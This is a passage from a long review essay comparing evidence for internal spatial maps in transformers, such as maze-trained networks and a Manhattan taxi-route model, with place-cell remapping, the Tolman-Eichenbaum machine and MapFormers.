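The agent's designers gave it place-cell signals during training and a slot for the goal's code. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, gave their network neither. They trained a three-layer transformer on thousands of small environments, and in each one it had to work out the best move from a record of earlier exploration. Each token in the record gave the place, the action, the next place and whether there was a reward for one step. The final token, called the query, gave the agent's current place, and the network had to output an action. Its weights stayed fixed in a new environment, so it could learn about that environment only from the record.

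In the first set of environments, the places formed a 5×5 grid. A random list of ten numbers identified each square, and the lists changed with every environment, so the network could not recognise squares from earlier environments. The network usually did about as well as possible once the record included a single visit to the reward.

For the shortcut test, Fang and Rajan gave the network a record of one roundabout path from a start to the goal, then let it choose its own route from the same start. It took the shortest route in over 60% of cases, often through squares that were not in the record. Random moves would have produced the shortest route 2% of the time. The test covered only two arrangements of start, goal and path, each with 100 different sets of numbers labelling the squares. The results therefore show that the ability does not depend on particular labels, but they are much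 weaker evidence of how well the network would do across all possible journeys on the grid.

Fang and Rajan then looked at how the network chose its moves. Linear probes that they tested on new environments could read the agent's position on the grid by the second layer, with an average error of less than one square. They could also read the angle from the agent to the goal. The proposed method has three steps:

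1. The network uses the record to assign each place a position on a flat grid, apparently by joining up neighbouring steps. In the first layer, the tokens for steps attend mostly to tokens for nearby places, and in the second they attend more widely.
2. In the second layer, it compares the position of the current place with that of the goal and finds the angle between them.
3. It moves in the direction closest to that angle.

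This would be a version of g − s, although the probes recovered only the angle of the displacement. The evidence about its length is indirect. The probes could predict a value that falls with distance from the goal, and they did so better when Fang and Rajan measured that distance in a straight line than when they counted moves. In the example above, A and B are 5 apart in a straight line but 7 moves apart on the grid. A network that had learned how many moves were left should have shown the opposite pattern.

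### Decisions without the places in between

A network that planned its route step by step would need to look up the places between the start and the goal. Fang and Rajan tested for this by blocking, one layer at a time, the query's attention to every token that mentioned a given place. Blocking tokens for the places in between had no effect on the network's choices, but in the second layer, blocking tokens for places near the agent or the goal reduced performance. A separate method, which estimates how much each token contributes to the output, gave the same result. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network does not plan a path when it makes a decision.

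The test does not rule out that the network did some of the work on the route before the query read the record, because tokens in the record can also exchange information. The probes decoded the angle to the goal from these tokens too. But a token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so a step recorded before the agent first found the reward cannot contain the goal's direction. The network did equally well from places that appeared only in that early part of the record, so in those cases, at least, it probably calculated the direction when it made the decision.

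Fang and Rajan do not report changing the angle inside the network to see whether the agent turns. The blocking experiment shows which memories the decision depends on, but not that the network uses the particular angle the probes found. Banino and colleagues' swapped goal code is better evidence on this point.

The input also contained some of the geometry. Squares that were closer together in a straight line had more similar numbers, so the network did not have to learn the layout purely from the steps in the record. Its internal arrangement of the squares matched the grid more closely as the record grew longer, so it also learned from experience. Fang and Rajan repeated several of their analyses with unrelated numbers for each place, but in a different type of maze. It would be useful to know whether the network still finds shortcuts in the grid when the numbers are unrelated.

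### One frame for many environments

The network used much the same internal code for a given square in every environment, even though the numbers identifying the square differed each time. Fang and Rajan measured this by comparing the network's activity across 100 test grids. With a very short record, the activity was similar for all squares. As the record grew, the activity for the top-left square in one environment, for example, became much more similar to the activity for the top-left square in another than to the activity for other squares. The codes for goal squares also became alike across environments, although the goals were in different places.

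This alignment lets the network use the same calculation in every environment to turn a pair of positions into an angle, rather than needing a new one for each set of axes. Bush and colleagues make a similar argument for grid cells, which keep the same relationships to one another in every environment the animal visits. Fang and Rajan compare their result with the theory that the hippocampus stores what is particular to one setting and the entorhinal cortex stores the structure that settings share.

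Like Baumgartner and colleagues' grids, the shared frame could also have formed simply because the layout never changed during training and the network could learn it once. The experiment therefore did not test whether the network can build a frame for a layout it has never seen.

### A different method in a branching maze

Fang and Rajan trained the same design separately on tree-shaped mazes. From the entrance, or root, each junction splits in two, and the reward is at the end of one of the branches. The full version has seven levels and 127 places. At each place, the agent can go back towards the root, take the left or right branch, or stay.

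A straight-line vector is nearly useless in this maze. If someone draws the maze on paper with its 64 end points in a row, the two in the middle are side by side, so the vector between them is short. But they are on opposite halves of the tree, and the only route between them goes up to the root and down again, which takes 12 moves.

The network learned a method that suits this geometry. The agent needs to turn left or right at only six places, those on the path from the root to the reward. Everywhere else, the correct move is back towards the root. According to Fang and Rajan, the network works backwards from the reward through the steps in its record and tags those on the path from the root to the reward. At each decision, it checks whether any tagged step involves the current place. If one does, the network reads the correct turn from that step. Otherwise, the agent heads for the root.

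Probes could read the tag from the tokens in the record. They could also read which action would reverse each step, which the network needs when it has seen a passage only in the other direction. Accuracy for the tags improved first at the ends of the path and later in the middle, as one would expect if the network joins the path piece by piece.

The attention experiments support the same account. When Fang and Rajan let the query in the last layer attend only to steps that involved the current place, the network's choices did not get worse. The same was true when only tagged steps remained, whether these led towards the reward or away from it. When only untagged steps remained, the network's choices on the path got worse.

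High accuracy could be misleading in this maze. A network that always moved towards the root would be right at 120 of the 126 places other than the reward, or about 95%, yet never reach the reward. Fang and Rajan's network did tend to move towards the root when they removed the reward from the record, so its correct moves at the other six places are the evidence that it had learned the route. It also did better than a standard learning method that stores a value for each action at each place. That method had trouble with starting points that the agent had visited only after its last reward, because it could not work out how to reverse the steps taken since. The network could, so its method is more than a table of moves that once led to the reward.

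The two versions of the network have the same architecture, but only the one trained on grids has anything like a vector code. The tree version keeps a coarse record of the branches, with tags that serve only one goal. If the reward moved, most of the tags would be wrong, whereas coordinates would still be correct and only g would need to change. The tree version therefore fails the vector criterion. However, a network that met the criterion would gain little in this maze, because knowing the direction to a goal is almost no help in choosing the branch that leads there.

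So a vector code is evidence of how a network has solved a particular problem, not of what transformers in general can represent. Its absence means little unless direction and distance would have helped solve that problem. Manhattan falls somewhere between the two mazes, since its streets are close to a grid but many are one-way. A transformer trained on taxi routes there internally represents the direction to the destination.

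## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes

Two teams have studied the same network trained on Manhattan taxi routes and reached opposite conclusions about its map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), the first team, Vafa, Chen and colleagues, built a street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. They wrote each ride as a starting point, a destination, a list of turns such as "N, NW, E", and an end marker. The list does not name the intersections along the way.

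There were three training sets. The first contained the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014. The second contained the shortest routes recomputed for 50 versions of the city, each with its street lengths randomly altered, as traffic might alter them. The third contained random walks, which start at a random intersection and make random legal turns. The "destination" of a random walk is wherever it ends.

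The networks did well on the usual tests. They produced complete legal routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of starting points and destinations that were not in the training data. Of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes, 97% were the shortest possible. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection correctly at least 91% of the time.

New pairs of intersections are a weaker test than they seem, because a training ride that passes through intersection A on its way to B gives the model practice at getting from A to B, even if no training ride starts at A. Success on new pairs therefore does not rule out a place–goal table like the one for the town with 16 corners. For Manhattan, the table would need about 21 million entries.

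### Compression and distinction

In some worlds, legal moves are easy to predict. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a network that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. Their own measures cover more than the next move.

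The *compression* measure tests whether a network treats two routes to the same intersection alike. The team generates two partial routes of equal length that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. They sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route, then check the probability the network gives each move in those continuations after the second route. If any move falls below 1%, the pair fails. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

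The *distinction* measures test whether a network separates different places. In the town with 16 corners, suppose one history ends at (3,2) and another at (2,2), which permit the same next moves. Five sequences of up to three moves are legal from both corners until the last move, which is legal only from (3,2). One is west, west. The other four add a move north or south before the final move west. Now suppose a network accepts four sequences after the first history and rejects them after the second. Three of them are among the five, and the fourth is illegal from both corners. The network's scores are

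recall = distinguishing sequences it found / all distinguishing sequences = 3/5

precision = distinguishing sequences it found / all sequences it treated as distinguishing = 3/4

The Manhattan networks scored as follows, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Training routes | Rides | Weights in network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
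| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost always told different places apart, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. But the compression test is very strict. Thirty continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 moves, so if errors were independent, a disagreement on one move in 3,500 would fail half the pairs. The score also depends on the 1% cut-off. In a smaller run with a cut-off of one in 10,000, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures. With a cut-off of one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. The team considers its conclusions stable across these settings.

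### The reconstructed map and the detours

To see what city the routes implied, Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 rides from each network and used an algorithm to fit a street map to them. The algorithm keeps the intersections in their true positions and uses real streets wherever it can. When a ride makes an illegal turn, the algorithm adds a street to a nearby intersection, choosing the one that lets the ride continue for longest. The random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

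As a control, the team introduced random errors into legal rides at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so they concluded that the network was not just making a few copying mistakes while using the right map. However, the control covers only isolated mistakes. Changing a single move leaves the rest of the ride intact, whereas a network that has lost track of its position may make several more errors.

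The team then tested the networks with detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn. They picked this turn at random or, in the adversarial version, picked the one the network gave the lowest probability. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the share of rides that were still valid.

| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
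|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest | adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

These detours leave every street open, unlike those in animal experiments, and the forced turns appear in the network's input. The network has to find a route from an unexpected place but never has to adjust to a change in the map.

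Vafa and colleagues concluded that all three networks were "very far from recovering the true street map". They argued that a network can perform impressively with an incoherent world model and then fail on a slightly different task. But a transformer can pass their tests. Othello-GPT scored 0.98 on compression when trained on random games, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal with detours. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, and nearly all its games failed once the team forced 10% of the moves.

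### Do networks group states by their legal moves?

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how trained networks other than the taxi ones generalise when they learn a new task from a few examples. One of their worlds was a line of five positions, where the moves were left, right and stay. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a trained network on 100 sequences of moves with the matching labels. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

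A network that generalises by position should give the same label to any two new sequences that end at the same position, and unrelated labels to sequences that end at different positions. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.48 on the first requirement and 0.68 on the second. Yet before fine-tuning, its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

The transformer separated the three middle positions on the line, which all permit the same moves, less well than it separated positions with different legal moves (0.63 against 0.71). The gap was larger for Othello boards (0.46 against 0.63). When the team fine-tuned another type of network to output the whole Othello board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks often recover just enough of the state to work out which moves are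 legal next.

Training on games did teach the transformer something useful about the board. After further training, it correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. The low scores show that the network does not readily generalise by state from a few examples, but its activations may still contain the state.

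### Evidence of a map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues analysed the activations of the random-walk network from 2024, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average across all intersections. They treat the resulting vector as the network's *feature* for that intersection. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. On rides not used to compute the averages, this method at layer 18 was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

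The 2024 probe had already shown that the information was present. To test whether the network uses it, Beckmann and colleagues edited the network's representation of the taxi's position. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. After the prompt took the taxi to the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's feature at layer 11 and added the feature for the second. If the network uses this information, its next move should be the one that leads from the second intersection to the destination.

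This "teleportation" worked in 93% of 200 test scenes. The network never made that move without an edit, and it did so 8% of the time when the edit used the features of random intersections. In a larger test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked in most scenes for 94% of intersections and in every scene for 66%. Baumgartner and colleagues' experiment on small grids lacked this kind of edit.

A network could still pass this test without any record of where each move leads, so the team used two further tests to check whether the network had represented the streets. In the *steering* test, they inserted an intersection's feature, gave the network a move, and measured which of the 4,516 possible intersections had the feature that grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and the correct neighbour was in the top five for 93.3%. In the *probing* test, they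 trained a linear probe for each direction to predict the feature of the intersection that a move would reach. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves at intersections left out of their training, including moves the taxi did not make. With shuffled targets, accuracy was 0.03%.

The steering result is stronger evidence of use because the network itself produces the next position, while a probe may compute part of the result itself. The steering test also seems closer to Shea's exploitation condition, which concerns relations between states, although Beckmann and colleagues say that the teleportation edit meets it. Both tests also bear on the stronger sense of "world model". Steering shows that the network can update its position after a move, but not that it tries out moves before choosing one.

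### The goal compass

The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a plane in its activations where the angle represents the direction from the current intersection to the destination. They found it by sorting rides into 16 groups by that direction and comparing the groups' average activations. On held-out rides, the angle had a median error of 18° at layer 16.

When the team set the compass to a chosen direction at every move, the taxi travelled that way, with a median deviation of 18° over 12 moves. When they removed the plane, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane had no such effect. This is better evidence than Fang and Rajan's that a transformer uses a direction to its goal, but it supports only half of the vector criterion because the plane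 gives no distance.

The network can also take much more direct routes than the random walks it learned from. Its successful rides were at first 3.7 times as long as the shortest route on average. The team cut this to 1.26 times by subtracting a single vector from the network's activations, though the share of rides that stopped at the destination fell from 95% to 89%. A table of typical random-walk moves would not explain such direct routes, but a compass combined with a list of legal moves might.

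### How overlapping position codes cause errors

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the network's illegal moves to mistakes about where the taxi is. The features for thousands of intersections overlap, which researchers call superposition, because 90% of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48°, so activity along one produces about two-thirds as much activity along the other.

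Suppose the signal for the true position has a strength of 500. The nearest wrong feature then has a strength of about 333, which leaves a gap of 167. If the signal drops to 240, the gap shrinks to 80, and unrelated activity of about 50 can make the signal for the wrong intersection the strongest. These strengths are close to ones the team measured.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many moves and is far from its destination. Such states are rare in training because random walks tend to end near where they began. The median distance from start to destination was 9 moves in training but 32 in the rides used to reconstruct the map. States with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of training states. In new rides the team generated to match the reconstruction test, they made up 5.4% of states and accounted for 57% of illegal moves. Adversarial detours push the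 taxi into similar states by repeatedly sending it away from its destination. A single forced turn did not weaken the signal more than an ordinary turn.

Overlap explains only some of the illegal moves behind the reconstructed map. In about half of them, features for other intersections interfered roughly as described above. In another 29%, the signal was so weak that the strongest wrong intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one, and the team says these cases go beyond superposition. That share rose to 49% on detours.

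### Why grouping by affordance can limit errors

The arrangement of the features makes many position errors harmless. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the feature was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's average. They call this *affordance packing*.

If the network mistakes one intersection for another with a similar feature, the two probably allow the same moves. For example, a taxi on a long avenue might be one block north of the position the network has encoded. If both corners allow only a move north or a turn east, the next move will be legal either way. The network may then recover, because it computes its position partly from several recent positions. In the harmless errors, the wrong intersection typically allowed all the same moves as the true one, whereas in one common type of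 harmful error it shared only about a third of them. Packing protects only against illegal moves, so a legal move chosen for the wrong corner can still take the taxi away from its destination.

The taxi network groups intersections by their legal moves, but it also distinguishes the individual intersections within each group. The grouping reported in 2025 therefore need not mean that a network has learned only which moves are legal. In a smaller random-walk network, which the team followed through 300,000 training steps, the groups appeared first. After 3,000 steps, its features gave the full set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections passed the 90% test for reading the taxi's position. By the end, 99.6% passed. Vafa and colleagues did not test the taxi network, so their results for Othello and the five-position line still stand.

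### Strengthening the position signal

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the feature for the taxi's true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Success on adversarial detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. (The 2024 figure for these detours was 51%, with a standard error of 5 points, so part of the difference in the starting figure may be chance.)

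The edit therefore prevented about two-thirds of the failures in the first test but only about a quarter of the detour failures. Some detour failures do not involve illegal moves. In a run of 10,000 detour rides, the taxi made an illegal move on 26% and stopped in the wrong place on 11%. The edit also requires the researchers to track the taxi themselves, so it is useful for diagnosing the problem but is not a practical fix.

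### Other training data and another training objective

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried to improve the map by changing how the network learns. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so nothing forces it to summarise the ride so far in one place. Their method adds a small second network, used only in training, that must predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token:

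predicted h(t + 1) = f(h(t), token t + 1)

Here h(t) is the final layer's output after t tokens. The transformer learns to make its states predictable in this way while also learning to predict tokens. Teoh and colleagues prove that if it succeeds perfectly at both, each state must contain everything in the history that matters for predicting the future. In a taxi ride, that would be the current intersection and the destination.

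They trained narrower 48-layer networks on the random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. With random detours on 75% of moves, 95% of rides were valid after training with the new method and 85% after ordinary training. Another method, training the network to predict several tokens ahead, also reached 95%. The new method scored best on compression, at 0.71 compared with 0.65 for ordinary training.

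Beckmann and colleagues compared these networks with the three from 2024, using their own tests and adversarial detours:

| Training | Intersections read at least 90% of the time | Intersections where teleportation usually works | Streets found by probing | Compass error when steered | Success on detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
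| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small network, next-latent | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

The networks trained on shortest routes have a working compass but show little sign of a usable map. The type of route seems to matter more than the amount of training. The network trained with simulated traffic has the same design as the large random-walk network and processed almost twice as many tokens, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. Random-walk training also gave the clearest evidence of a map on small grids.

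The low scores for reading intersections are partly due to the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route network, a linear probe read the position correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the method based on averages. But editing along the probe's directions changed the network's next move as predicted only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the averages. This network contains much more information about position than it uses.

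Next-latent training improved the encoding of streets but hardly changed success on adversarial detours. Both small networks did better on detours than the large one, though their teleportation scores were slightly lower. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that longer training may partly explain this. The small networks also lost track of their position less often.

### What the second analysis reverses

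The later work reverses the conclusion that the random-walk network's internal map is incoherent. The reconstructed map shows the routes the network produced, including those it produced after losing its place, rather than the map it stores.

Low compression does not show that the network failed to recognise that two routes led to the same place either. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection from the network after both routes in all of them, including the 94 that failed. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from a few moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so the failures arose after the intersection, on the long continuations.

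The 2024 measurements still hold, and so does a version of the conclusion. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a world as accepting exactly the sequences that are legal in it, and the random-walk network still doesn't meet that definition. Their conclusion also looks right for the two networks trained on shortest routes, which have some information about position but cannot handle frequent detours. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the new analysis.

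The random-walk network has an accurate map but uses it unreliably. Under heavy adversarial detours, it fails more than a third of the time, and it still fails more than a quarter of the time when its position is corrected after every move. Someone relying on it for directions would have good reason to care more about these failures than about the accuracy of its map.

The tests also covered only routes through an unchanged city. Each street appeared hundreds of thousands of times in training, on average, so the network could easily have memorised the streets one by one. Closing some streets for a whole ride, and telling the network which ones, would test whether it can plan around a change.

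## Remapping between environments

The taxi networks learned one city that never changed. An animal must navigate many places, and a white wall may be next to the food in one and far from it in another. Place cells respond to such differences by *remapping*: some stop firing, some start, and some shift their place fields.

For *The Effects of Changes in the Environment on the Spatial Firing*, Muller and Kubie (1987) recorded place cells while rats chased food pellets around a grey cylinder with a white card on its wall. In a cylinder twice as wide and twice as high, 36% of the cells kept their place field at the same relative position, 52% fired in a very different pattern, and 12% were almost silent in both cylinders. When the floor was rectangular instead of round, the researchers could not predict a cell's new pattern from its old one. The old pattern generally returned when the rat went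 back to the original cylinder.

Other changes left the map intact. When Muller and Kubie rotated the card, the place fields rotated with it. When they removed the card, the fields kept their size, shape and distance from the wall but rotated to unpredictable angles. A place cell therefore does not simply respond to one visible cue.

In 2005, Stefan Leutgeb and colleagues separated two kinds of remapping in *Independent Codes for Spatial and Episodic Memory in Hippocampal Neuronal Ensembles*. They either changed the colour or shape of a box in one room, or put identical boxes in two rooms. These are the results for CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus:

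| What changed | Median correlation between a cell's two firing maps | Median change in firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 1.3-fold |
| Colour of the box | 0.82 | 3.9-fold |
| Shape of the box | 0.83 | 6.9-fold |
| Room | −0.10 | 61.6-fold |

A new colour or shape caused *rate remapping*, in which place fields stay where they are but firing rates change. A new room caused *global remapping*, in which both locations and rates become unrelated to the old ones. In *partial remapping*, some cells keep their fields and others do not. *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference* (Sanders, Wilson and Gershman, 2020) argues that these categories blur into one another and that "virtually all remapping is partial remapping".

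### What grid cells preserve

Grid cells change much less than place cells. *Hippocampal remapping and grid realignment in entorhinal cortex* (Fyhn, Hafting and colleagues, 2007) found that grid cells' firing fields stayed in place during rate remapping. During global remapping, the fields of neighbouring grid cells shifted and rotated together, so if one cell's fields are 10 cm along the grid from another's in the first room, they are still 10 cm along the grid in the second. The paper concluded that the brain can use the same mechanism to update its estimate of the animal's position in every environment.

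In *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping*, a 2025 preprint, Lykken, Kanter and colleagues found that each module of grid cells shifts by its own amount. This could help explain why place cells rearrange so thoroughly, which would be hard to account for if all grid cells shifted together. When the modules' shifts were more alike, place cells remapped only partially.

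A simplified one-dimensional example shows how shifts in grid modules can move or silence a place field. Suppose a place cell fires only where a module with a scale of 50 cm and a module with a scale of 30 cm both start their cycles. On a track one metre long, that happens only at 0 cm. If both modules shift by 10 cm, the place field moves to 10 cm. If the first shifts by 10 cm and the second by 20 cm, the nearest point where both cycles start is at 110 cm, beyond the end of the track, so the cell does not fire on the track. In both cases, the relations between cells within each module stay the same.

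### Remapping as inference

Sensory changes alone do not predict when place cells will remap. *Hippocampal Signatures of Episodic Memory* describes an experiment in which researchers swapped a black card in the enclosure for a white one. Few place cells changed the first time, but after several swaps the cells began to respond differently to the two cards.

Sanders and colleagues propose that remapping reflects the animal's belief about which environment it is in. The animal cannot observe this "hidden state" directly and has to infer it by Bayes' rule:

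P(environment | observations) ∝ P(observations | environment) × P(environment)

Suppose a rat visits two boxes equally often. The first smells of lemon 90% of the time and the second 30%. If the rat smells lemon, the probability that it is in the first box is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. In the model, each hidden state (here, each box) has its own map, and the brain activates each map in proportion to the probability of its state, so uncertainty about the state produces partial remapping.

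The animal can also conclude that it is somewhere new, but the model initially treats a small number of environments as more likely. This explains why rats that alternate between a square and a circular box may use much the same map at first and separate maps later, once many visits have outweighed that initial bias. In a simulation with four cues, changing one or two left the model uncertain, while changing all four led it to infer a new environment.

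The model can explain many different results, which makes it harder to test. When one laboratory tried to replicate another's six-day training procedure exactly, it found partial instead of complete remapping. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to unreported differences in the animals' experience. They also predict, more specifically, that rats used to a highly variable cue should remap less when that cue takes a new value. They note that a preprint reported a similar result after they submitted their paper.

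There is also evidence that the hippocampus takes part in this sort of inference. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024) found that mice need the lower part of the hippocampus to infer which of two hidden contexts applies when they choose between two options. But the task did not involve navigation, so the results provide little evidence about whether changes in place fields guide the inference.

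### When behaviour survives remapping

If an animal navigates by its place cells, it should make mistakes when they remap. Kathryn Jeffery and colleagues (2003) trained rats on a spatial task that depends on the hippocampus. When they changed the box so that the place cells remapped completely, the rats went on performing the task.

The rats may have relied on signals that had not changed, such as the directional signal from head-direction cells or the relations among grid cells. Or perhaps other parts of the brain could guide such a familiar task. In either case, the neural code can change without affecting the animal's behavior.

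Other evidence suggests that remapping does matter. *Social Learning of a Spatial Task by Observation Alone* cites a 2017 experiment by Kanter and colleagues, in which artificially induced remapping impaired rodents' spatial memory. But the team induced it by activating neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which could have disrupted memory in some other way. *Remapping and realignment in the human hippocampal formation predict context-dependent spatial behavior* reports a link between changes in brain activity and behaviour in people who had learned where objects were in two virtual environments, but this is only a correlation.

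### What the criterion asks of a network

Almost any change of input changes a network's activations, so changed activations alone do not meet this criterion. The animal experiments suggest a stricter version. If two contexts call for different responses to the same input, the network should have a separate code for each context. When an old context returns, its code should return. If the contexts share a structure, the relations among the coded states should stay the same across them.

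Suppose the taxi driver from the town with 16 corners starts work in a second town with the same street plan but different street names. A driver with one lookup table per town would have separate codes and could return to the old one, but would have to fill in the new table from scratch. A driver who kept the plan and replaced only the names could, after visiting every corner in 15 moves, predict where the nine unused streets lead. A map therefore differs from a set of tables because the relations between places carry over to the new town.

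The case of Jeffery's rats suggests that researchers should also test the network's code for the context with an intervention.

Returning to an old code lets an agent adapt faster. *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* (Ito and Toyoizumi, 2024) describes a model of the hippocampus in which prediction errors trigger remapping. When an environment came back, most of the simulated agents switched to the right behaviour after experiencing it once, because the old context was still in memory.

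Networks can also develop aligned maps through training. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* describes recurrent networks trained to track their position on a circular route while remembering which of two contexts they were in. The networks developed a ring-shaped map for each context, and the two rings were aligned. They encoded position and context along perpendicular directions in their activity, so updating one did not disturb the other. The same solution worked in two-dimensional environments and with three or more contexts.

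### The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) presents a model designed to separate structure from content. The model moves through a graph, receives one observation and one action at a time, and predicts the next observation. It trains on graphs that share a structure but have different observations at each place.

The model has three kinds of code. The structural code *g*, which corresponds to grid cells, represents an abstract location. The sensory code *x* represents what the model observes. The combined code *p*, which corresponds to place cells, multiplies every element of *g* by every element of *x*, so it records what the model observed at each location.

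At each step, the model updates its location with a set of weights specific to the action it took:

g(t + 1) = σ(g(t) W_action)

where σ is a nonlinear function. It then uses the new location to retrieve the matching memory and reads the expected observation from it. The weights in W change slowly over many environments and capture the shared structure. A separate set of memory weights changes at every step and stores the contents of the current environment.

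For this to work, *g* must be the same whenever the model returns to a place, by any route. It must also handle relations where order matters. For instance, "uncle" must change *g* in the same way as "father" then "brother", but not "brother" then "father". In one of the team's examples, a model that knows the structure needs 18 steps to infer all 42 links in a graph.

After training, some units in *g* resembled grid cells, and some in *p* resembled place cells that remapped between environments. The model predicts that this remapping is not entirely random. Since each place cell combines a location code with a sensory code, its field should move only to places that match its grid-cell input. The team found support for this in simultaneous recordings of place and grid cells. Remapping can still look random because a grid cell fires in many places, so there are many places where the place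 cell's field could move.

### Its relation to transformers

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that the machine's memory retrieval is closely related to attention in transformers. They modified a transformer so that attention compares only positions and retrieves only observations:

prediction = softmax(e Eᵀ / √d) X

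Here *e* is the code for the current position, E contains the codes for earlier positions, X contains the observations made there, and *d* is the length of the codes. The softmax turns the similarity scores into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the model moves around a square, as in the loop test on small grids. It starts at a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and west back to the start. If its position codes track these moves, the last code matches the first, so attention retrieves "cat".

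The original machine stores the sum of its memories, each multiplied by itself. When it presents a query to this store, it retrieves every memory weighted by its similarity to the query. After some algebra, this becomes

prediction = α g Gᵀ X

where G contains the earlier locations and α is a constant. This is attention without the softmax. The derivation assumes a single retrieval step with no nonlinear function, and that training makes two extra weightings constant.

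The larger change to the transformer is that it updates its position code according to each action, just as the machine updates *g*, whereas standard transformers encode a token's place in the sequence. The learned codes resembled grid cells and band cells, which fire in parallel stripes. The modified transformer also learned from far fewer examples than the original machine, although the three researchers do not consider the comparison fair because they had not optimised the original machine's implementation.

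The equivalence therefore holds for a transformer with path integration built in, so it does not show that ordinary transformers, such as Othello-GPT, separate structure from content.

### MapFormers

Updating position one action at a time is slow, because transformers owe much of their efficiency to processing a whole sequence at once. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, solved this by representing actions as rotations. The network learns to assign each token a step size Δ, and it adds these up to get its current angle:

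θ(t) = ω × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)

where ω is a learned speed of rotation. For example, "east" might turn a code by 10°, "west" by −10°, and an observation such as "cat" by 0°. After east, cat, east and west, the code has turned by 10°, which means one step east. A computer can calculate all such running totals in parallel. The network uses several speeds at once, and it has to learn smaller ones for larger grids, because at 10° per step the code would be back where it started after 36 steps.

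MapFormers learn which tokens are actions by predicting the next token, whereas the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine must be given this information in advance. In one version of MapFormers, attention multiplies similarity in content by similarity in position. The other version rotates the vectors that attention compares. If the rotation angles were fixed, this version would be the same as RoPE, a common way of encoding word order.

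Rambaud and colleagues report near-perfect performance on tests that differed from the training data in ways that caused standard models to fail. These included sequences of brackets longer and more deeply nested than any in training. The parallel method works only if the order of actions doesn't affect where they lead. This is true of moves on a grid but not of family relations, which the network has to process one at a time.

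### MetaOthello

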